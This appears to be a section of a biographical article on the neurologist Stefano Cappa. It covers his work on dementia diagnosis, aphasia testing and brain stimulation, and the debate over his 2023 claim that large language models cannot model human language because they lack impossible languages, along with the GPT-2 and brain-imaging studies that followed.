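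Criteria from 1998 required a patient to have all five core features, and they missed many early cases. Rascovsky, Hodges and colleagues (2011), in *Sensitivity of revised diagnostic criteria for the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia*, proposed a more flexible rule. A patient with progressive decline has "possible" disease if he shows any three of six features, and "probable" disease if he also has functional decline and a typical brain scan. The 46 authors, including Cappa, tested the rule on the records of patients whose autopsies had confirmed the degeneration. In the 137 cases with enough information to apply both sets of criteria, the results were:

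| Criteria | Cases identified | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 72 | 53% |
| 2011, "possible" | 118 | 86% |
| 2011, "probable" | 104 | 76% |

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test identifies. The study could not measure specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the test correctly rules out, because everyone in the sample had the disease. The doctors who rated the records also knew that everyone had it, and only one doctor rated each case. Looser criteria are likely to catch more true cases but also more false ones. *Accuracy of clinical diagnosis of behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, a 2026 meta-analysis of nine studies with 1,130 patients, found this trade-off. It estimated sensitivity at 90% for the "probable" criteria and 70% for an early set of criteria, but the "probable" criteria had lower specificity.

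### Are biomarkers enough to diagnose Alzheimer's disease?

Alzheimer's disease involves two abnormal proteins, amyloid-beta in plaques between nerve cells and tau in tangles inside them. Doctors once needed an autopsy to confirm either. They can now detect both in living patients through biomarkers, which are measurable signs of disease, found with PET scans or in spinal fluid or blood. This raises the question of whether someone who has the proteins but no symptoms has the disease.

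Cappa has co-signed several papers by the International Working Group, which generally holds that abnormal biomarkers without symptoms are not enough for a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. In 2014, *Advancing research diagnostic criteria for Alzheimer's disease*, by Dubois, Feldman and colleagues, set out research criteria that combined a recognisable pattern of symptoms with biomarker evidence. It also described preclinical states. In 2018 the US National Institute on Aging and the Alzheimer's Association adopted a purely biological definition for research, under which a person with abnormal amyloid and tau has Alzheimer's disease even if their thinking and memory are normal.

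In *Clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease* (2021), Dubois, Villain and colleagues, again including Cappa, rejected that definition for clinical use. The twenty authors argued that the diagnosis requires both specific symptoms and positive biomarkers for amyloid and tau. They would call a healthy person with positive biomarkers "at risk".

Their main argument is that biomarkers predict decline poorly in healthy people. In one study they cite, 73 of 88 older people with amyloid showed no change after five years. In another, 111 of 137 were still cognitively unimpaired after six years. People with both proteins are at higher risk, but only 6 of 17 in a seven-year study developed mild impairment or dementia. These periods are short for a disease that develops over decades, so some of the stable participants may still decline. Estimates of lifetime risk partly answer this objection, putting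 the chance of Alzheimer's dementia in healthy people with amyloid at between 5% and 42%, depending on age and sex.

Dubois and colleagues also point out that old brains often contain several diseases at once. A patient with hallucinations and stiff, slow movement may have dementia with Lewy bodies, a different degenerative disease, and still test positive for Alzheimer's proteins. A diagnosis from biomarkers alone would misidentify the patient's main illness. For the same reason, the 2021 paper treats positive amyloid and tau tests as establishing Alzheimer's disease in patients with the logopenic variant of primary progressive aphasia, but as making it only probable in those with the semantic or nonfluent variant, whose symptoms more often have another cause.

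Supporters of a biological definition argue that the disease begins long before the symptoms. Jack (2025), in *Revised Criteria for Diagnosis and Staging of Alzheimer's Disease*, describes a continuum that starts with brain changes in people who feel well, and notes that regulators have approved treatments aimed at those changes. Supporters compare the disease to cancer, which doctors diagnose and treat before the patient notices anything. In *Alzheimer Disease as a Clinical-Biological Construct*, a later paper that Cappa also co-signed, Dubois, Villain and colleagues (2024) reply that the comparison suits people with rare mutations that almost always cause the disease, but not most older people with amyloid. They put the lifetime risk of Alzheimer's dementia for a 65-year-old man with amyloid at 21.9%, only 1.7 times the risk for a man of similar age without it. They do accept a diagnosis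 of "presymptomatic" disease for people whose biomarkers indicate that symptoms are close.

In practice, the two sides mostly agree about patients who have typical symptoms and positive tests. The Alzheimer's Association's 2024 criteria keep the biological definition but do not recommend testing healthy people, and *The 2024 NIA-AA biological definition of Alzheimer's disease* notes that they are not clinical practice guidelines. The remaining disagreement is mainly about what to tell a healthy person who already has a positive result. A drug that reliably prevented symptoms would strengthen the case for testing healthy people, as the 2021 paper concedes, but it would not make their future easier to predict.

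### Magnetic stimulation and naming

Cappa also worked on treatment. In studies led by the neuropsychologist Maria Cotelli, he and his colleagues tried transcranial magnetic stimulation on the prefrontal cortex of people with Alzheimer's disease, who often have trouble naming things. The technique uses a coil held against the head to produce a weak electric current in the cortex below.

The first study, in 2006, had 15 patients, who named pictures of objects and actions during real and sham stimulation. Real stimulation of either hemisphere improved the naming of actions but not of objects. The second, in 2008, had 24 patients. Those with mild disease again improved only on actions, while those with more advanced disease improved on both. Because the patients named the pictures during the stimulation, neither study could show a lasting benefit. In a third study, in 2011, patients had daily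 sessions over several weeks. Their understanding of spoken sentences improved, and the improvement was still present eight weeks later, but the study had only ten patients, too few to establish stimulation as a treatment.

### Pavia, Brescia and the SAND test

In 2013 Cappa moved to IUSS Pavia as professor of neurology and director of its biomedical courses. From 2016 to 2019 he was also scientific director of the San Giovanni di Dio Fatebenefratelli institute in Brescia, where he had run the neuropsychology laboratory in the late 1990s. In 2019 he became a consultant neurologist and coordinator of dementia research at the Mondino institute, a neurological hospital in Pavia.

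The 2011 classification of primary progressive aphasia listed what doctors should examine but deliberately left the choice of tests and cut-off scores to each clinic. In 2017 Eleonora Catricalà, Cappa and their colleagues published an Italian test for this purpose, the Screening for Aphasia in NeuroDegeneration, or SAND. *Neuroanatomical correlates of screening for aphasia in NeuroDegeneration (SAND) battery* lists its nine parts: picture naming, sentence comprehension, single-word comprehension, repetition of words and invented words, sentence repetition, reading, writing, semantic association and picture description. Together they cover the main differences between the variants. For example, a patient who understands single words but cannot repeat sentences fits the logopenic pattern better than the semantic one.

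The parts of the test are short, with maximum scores of 14 for picture naming and 8 for sentence comprehension (*A Multimodal Approach for Clinical Diagnosis and Treatment of Primary Progressive Aphasia*). This makes the test practical in a clinic, but leaves little room to measure small changes. Movement problems can also distort the scores. In *Clinical use of SAND battery to evaluate language*, Picillo, Cuoco and colleagues (2019), including Cappa, adapted the test for progressive supranuclear palsy, a disease that impairs movement and balance. They compared 51 patients with 28 people with Parkinson's disease and 30 healthy people, and dropped tasks, such as writing, that too many patients could not complete.

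Researchers have since used SAND to collect speech for computer analysis. In *Automated differentiation of non-fluent and logopenic primary progressive aphasia in Italian speakers* (2026), patients were recorded on a mobile device as they described the SAND picture, and software measured features of their speech. The non-fluent and logopenic variants are hard to tell apart by ear because both make speech slow and halting.

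In May 2026, IUSS Pavia listed Cappa as a contract lecturer and former full professor who coordinates the Dementia Research Center at Mondino. His publications from 2025 include Italian norms for a set of neuropsychological tests given remotely and a database of abstract concepts built with Catricalà and others. He has also worked at IUSS with the linguist Matteo Greco. In 2024 they published a reading experiment on expletive negation, in which a negative word does not make the sentence negative.

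## The 2023 article on large language models and the response to it, 2023–2026

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from a huge amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. To write a sentence, it predicts one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on such a model, in November 2022, and linguists soon began to argue about whether these systems could explain anything about human language.

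Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in the *New York Times* on 8 March 2023 that large language models learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility" (quoted in Bowers and Mitchell, *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, 2025). Chomsky holds that humans have an inborn universal grammar that rules some languages out. The linguist Tim Hunter explains the reasoning in Quanta Magazine's *Can AI Models Show Us How People Learn?* (2025), saying that it makes little sense to claim humans are hardwired to learn certain things unless they are also hardwired not to learn others. On this reasoning, a system that learns every language equally well is a poor model of a human learner.

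Four months later, Moro, Greco and Cappa (2023) made a similar case in *Large languages, impossible languages and human brains*, published in *Cortex*. All three worked at IUSS Pavia, and Cappa had studied syntax and the brain with Moro for more than twenty years. Cappa and Greco's reading experiment on negation came out the following year.

### The argument of the article

The article is a four-page viewpoint and reports no experiment on a language model. According to its abstract, two premises come before the main claim, one about the distinction between machines and humans and the other about the distinction between competence and performance.

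Chomsky distinguishes competence, which is what a speaker knows about his language, from performance, which is what he does with it on a particular occasion, when he may be tired, distracted or unable to remember how the sentence began. The distinction also matters in a neurological clinic, where the logopenic patients' weak memory for sounds probably made their grammar look worse than it was.

An LLM learns from text, which is a product of performance, and it produces probabilities. A grammatical sentence can be very improbable because it describes something odd, while an ungrammatical one can be fairly probable because many people make the same mistake. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) cites work by Fox and Katzir that criticises LLMs for not distinguishing correct sentences from likely ones, or competence from performance. Researchers can partly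 avoid the problem by comparing the probabilities of two sentences that differ in a single grammatical detail.

The main claim of the 2023 article is that impossible languages exist for humans but have no equivalent for LLMs. The three authors conclude that LLMs are unsuitable models of the human language faculty, especially from a neurobiological point of view. *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) quotes the article's statement that the distinction between possible and impossible languages "cannot be formulated by definition for LLM".

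Taken literally, "by definition" would mean that no experiment could count against the claim. But the design of an LLM's network may make some rules harder for it to learn than others, even though nobody gives it a list of forbidden rules. Researchers can only find out whether it does by training the network.

The neurobiological part of the claim recalls the San Raffaele experiments, in which area 44 responded differently to possible and impossible rules. Moro (2023) makes this connection himself in *Embodied syntax*, where he argues that the brain's architecture determines which languages are impossible, and that impossible languages therefore provide an objective boundary between brains and machines. The argument depends on those experiments, which could not separate an inborn constraint from the effect of long practice.

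### The first objection: no model was named

In *A reply to Moro et alia's claim* (2024), the linguist Stela Manova objected to the lack of evidence, pointing out that neither the *Cortex* article nor a letter to *Nature* by Bolhuis, Crain, Fong and Moro named an LLM that had produced an impossible language. She asked what text such a model had learned from, what tokens it used, and what would happen to a child who heard only an impossible language. She thought nobody could run either experiment yet, because training the model would cost millions of dollars and produce something useless, and raising a child this way would be unethical.

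The claim she disputes, that LLMs "can produce 'impossible' languages", uses the wording of the *Nature* letter, which Cappa did not sign. Her complaint about evidence still applies to the *Cortex* article. Kallini and colleagues report that Chomsky, Moro and their co-authors had cited only one experimental paper on the subject, by Mitchell and Bowers in 2020. That paper showed that recurrent neural networks, an older design than the one behind ChatGPT, could learn to match verbs to their subjects even in unnatural languages, such as English with reversed sentences.

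Manova overestimated the computing required. Small models are enough to compare how easily a network learns two languages, and Ziv and colleagues later completed all their training runs in about 81 hours of processor time. The experiment with the child still cannot be done.

### Training GPT-2 on altered English

Kallini and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, a version of a model OpenAI released in 2019, from scratch on English text they had altered in different ways. They ran the training five times for each altered language and tested the models on new sentences as training went on.

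They measured learning by perplexity, which indicates how badly a model predicts a text. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the actual next token had probability *p*, its surprisal is −log₂ *p*, so a token with a probability of one eighth has a surprisal of 3. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to pick from eight equally likely tokens. The faster perplexity falls during training, the faster the model is learning.

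| Alteration | What it does to a sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | Puts the tokens in a new random order every time | Highest |
| Shuffle by length | Gives all sentences of the same length the same new order | Second highest |
| Local shuffle | Rearranges tokens within groups of 3, 5 or 10 | Lower, and lowest for groups of 3 |
| Reversal | Turns all or part of the sentence backwards | Close to the control |
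| Moved marker | Puts a singular or plural marker four tokens or words after the verb | Very close to the control |

The unaltered or least altered version of English had the lowest perplexity in each group. Kallini and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 does not learn impossible languages as well as natural ones, contrary to what Chomsky and the *Cortex* article had claimed. But the difference was largest for shuffled text, which hardly resembles any rule that Cappa and Moro had studied. It was smallest for the moved marker, which is closest to their rules because the learner has to count.

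Kallini and colleagues therefore looked more closely at the marker, which came directly after the verb in the control language. GPT-2 predicted it best there, but also learned to predict it when it came four tokens or four words later. They suggest that GPT-2 learns natural languages more easily because words that help to predict one another usually stand close together in them. Such an advantage would not require a universal grammar.

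Tim Hunter published an objection in 2025, which Ziv and colleagues cite. He argued that the study does not compare impossible languages with languages whose rules depend on phrases. The control marker comes directly after the verb, which is also a fixed distance, so a model can learn the rule without recognising where a phrase begins or ends. The possible rules in the 2002 brain experiment had a similar weakness.

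### The same test in nine languages

Ziv and colleagues first released their study in October 2025 and revised it in March 2026. They trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text in Danish, English, Finnish, French, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian and Russian, and on six altered versions of each. This gave 54 comparisons between a real language and an impossible one. The real language was easier for the model in 28 of them, which is no better than chance.

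Swapping neighbouring tokens made eight of the nine languages harder for GPT-2 to learn, but reversing whole sentences made only two harder. Difficulty also varied more between real languages than between a language and its altered versions. Ordinary Russian and Italian were both harder than every altered version of the other seven languages.

Counting how often the real language is easier to learn gives a tiny difference the same weight as a large one. This objection does little to defend the earlier conclusion, because in most pairs the two learning curves were almost identical. A more serious problem is that fully reversed English was slightly harder to learn than its control in the 2024 study but easier in the later one. The two teams used different training texts, divided them into tokens differently and changed the learning rate in different ways. Ziv and colleagues admit that such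 choices could change the results, but argue that a sound measure should not be so sensitive to them. Their argument is a reason to distrust the measure, including when its results support their own position.

Both teams used GPT-2, which is very small and old by 2026 standards. Their results may not hold for current models, as Ziv and colleagues acknowledge. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) tested multilingual models and reported the finding in their title, *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*. They caution that a pattern that is wrong in one language may occur in another that the model has learned.

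Bowers and Mitchell accept that GPT-2 has trouble with some impossible languages but deny that this is evidence against Chomsky. They argue that a random shuffle is hard because it leaves no word order to learn. Shuffling by length creates a different random language for each sentence length, so the model has to learn many languages instead of one. They also point out that any learning method that does well on one kind of data must do badly on another. They consider it more important that models learn some impossible languages, such as partly reversed English, almost as easily as real ones, and regard this as enough to refute the idea that LLMs are adequate models of human language learning.

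Their explanation fits the pattern in the table, where the most disordered languages have the highest perplexity. But their standard for refutation is hard to apply to people, because adults can also learn impossible rules.

### Why ease of learning and brain activity are different evidence

In the 2002 experiment, the volunteers learned possible and impossible rules about equally well, and only their brain activity differed. If the researchers had measured only how easily people learned the rules, as the GPT-2 studies did with the models, they would have found no preference for possible languages in humans either.

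A model that finds impossible rules harder therefore behaves differently from those volunteers, and equal ease of learning does not by itself set a model apart from them. Bowers and Mitchell could reasonably reply that solving a puzzle in a scanner is not the same as acquiring a first language. But that shifts the question to how children learn, and nobody can raise a child on an impossible language. Leivada and colleagues also note that the human evidence is narrower than the debate suggests. They describe it as showing that the brain's language networks become less active when people process impossible structures.

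A closer parallel would be a part of an LLM that works on possible rules but not impossible ones. Kallini and colleagues came close to testing for this in another experiment with the verb markers. They gave GPT-2 the same sentence with a singular and a plural subject, then copied internal values from the plural version into the singular one. By trying different layers and positions, they could see which values made the model switch to the plural marker.

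The models for the control rule and for both counting rules handled agreement in the same way, although the control model learned to do so earlier in training. This similarity fits the claim of Moro, Greco and Cappa better than the perplexity results do. The evidence covers only one kind of agreement in one small model, and Hunter's objection to the control rule applies here too.

### Damaging a model and comparing it with people with aphasia

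The lesion method, which Cappa used early in his career, is another way to compare an LLM with a brain. In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) damaged a model and compared its errors with those of people who had aphasia after a stroke. Their database covered 410 patients, but only 214 had records complete enough for the picture-naming analysis and 184 for the sentence-completion analysis.

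The researchers used a 13-billion-parameter model that can process both pictures and text. They added varying amounts of random noise to some of the connections in one of its 40 layers at a time, then gave it the same tests as the patients. They sorted the errors into types, such as semantic errors ("goat" for "sheep") and sound errors ("sheeb" for "sheep").

They had already built a statistical model that estimated the damage in 24 brain regions from a patient's errors. When they gave it the LLM's errors, it produced a map of an imaginary brain lesion, which they compared with the average lesion of the five patients whose errors were most similar to the LLM's. The match was better than for patients chosen at random in 67% of the naming conditions and 68% of the sentence-completion conditions. The improvement was usually small, with a median rise in the correlation of 0.07 for naming and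 0.08 for sentence completion.

This shows that a damaged LLM can make errors in roughly the proportions seen in some patients, but it is only weak evidence that the LLM is organised like a brain. The statistical model was trained only on patients, so it would predict a human-like lesion from any human-like mixture of errors, whatever had produced them. Fridriksson and colleagues maintain that the method does not guarantee a match, but agree that the LLM's internal organisation remains an open question. They also found fewer errors of sound in the LLM than in patients, probably because it works with tokens and does not assemble words from sounds. Two of the authors own stakes in companies that hold patents on the technique.

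Neither test examined syntax, so the study provides no direct evidence about impossible languages. A more relevant experiment would test whether damaging part of an LLM can impair its use of possible rules without impairing its use of impossible ones.

### Predicting brain responses in 21 languages

On 23 November 2026, Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and two colleagues published *A shared meaning component across languages in the human brain* in *Nature Neuroscience*. According to Veerakone's *Many languages, one common neural code* (2026), they used a multilingual LLM to convert each phrase or sentence into a list of numbers, then trained a second program, called an encoding model, to predict from these numbers how the brain responds to the same words.

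The preprint *Multilingual Computational Models Capture a Shared Meaning Component in Brain Responses* combines existing fMRI scans for 12 languages with new scans for nine others. Encoding models reliably predicted brain responses within each language, and a model trained on some languages also worked for languages it had not been trained on. Venzhega (2026), in the newspaper *Izvestia*, gives the example of a model trained on responses to French that predicted part of the response to Vietnamese. These languages sound very different, so meaning is probably what carries over.

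The study provides good evidence that an LLM represents some of the same information about meaning as the brain's language areas. It does not show that the two derive meaning in the same way, since an encoding model can succeed by using any information they share. All 21 languages in the study are also possible human languages. The brain could treat meaning similarly in French and Vietnamese, and an LLM could capture this, even if Moro, Greco and Cappa are right about syntax.

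Researchers have disputed this kind of match before. In 2021, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that models better at predicting the next word also fitted brain activity more closely, MIT News reported. A 2024 reanalysis attributed much of the similarity to how the data had been divided for testing and to simple features of the recordings, according to Dolan (2026), in *Human brains track who did what to whom*.

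Dolan also describes a study in *eLife* that is closer to Cappa's interest in syntax. James Fodor, Carsten Murawski and Shinsuke Suzuki wrote 108 sentences, including pairs with nearly the same words in different roles. For example, a cameraman brings equipment to a director in one sentence, and the director brings the cameraman to the equipment in another. They analysed scans of 30 people reading the sentences and found that brain activity fitted the lists of numbers from five language models less well than it fitted models that explicitly record who does what.

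This supports the view that LLMs can match the brain on vocabulary while organising sentences differently. But one of the better-fitting models used GPT-4 to label the roles in each sentence, so an LLM could evidently work out who did what to whom, even if the numbers taken from language models did not reflect it strongly. The result is stronger evidence against using those numbers to model the brain than against the ability of LLMs to analyse a sentence.

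Steigman (2025), in *How Your Brain Understands Language May Be More Like AI*, reports a Hebrew University study that also involved Broca's area. The study recorded electrical activity in people's brains as they listened to a story, and later responses in Broca's area matched deeper layers of a language model. Because it measured the timing of responses to an ordinary story, the study does not show whether the model would treat an impossible rule as the brain does. Testing that would require giving the same possible and impossible rules to people in a scanner and to an LLM, and comparing what happens inside each.

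### Cappa's public statements on AI

The 2023 article is Cappa's only known public statement on artificial intelligence, and it does not address AI safety, risk or regulation. He did not co-write the 2024 letter to *Nature* or *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), in which Bolhuis, Moro, Crain and Fong say that LLMs do not help explain the cognitive architecture that lets children acquire language. His podcast for the European Academy of Neurology, *From Gesture to Language*, is about the motor system and the evolution of language.
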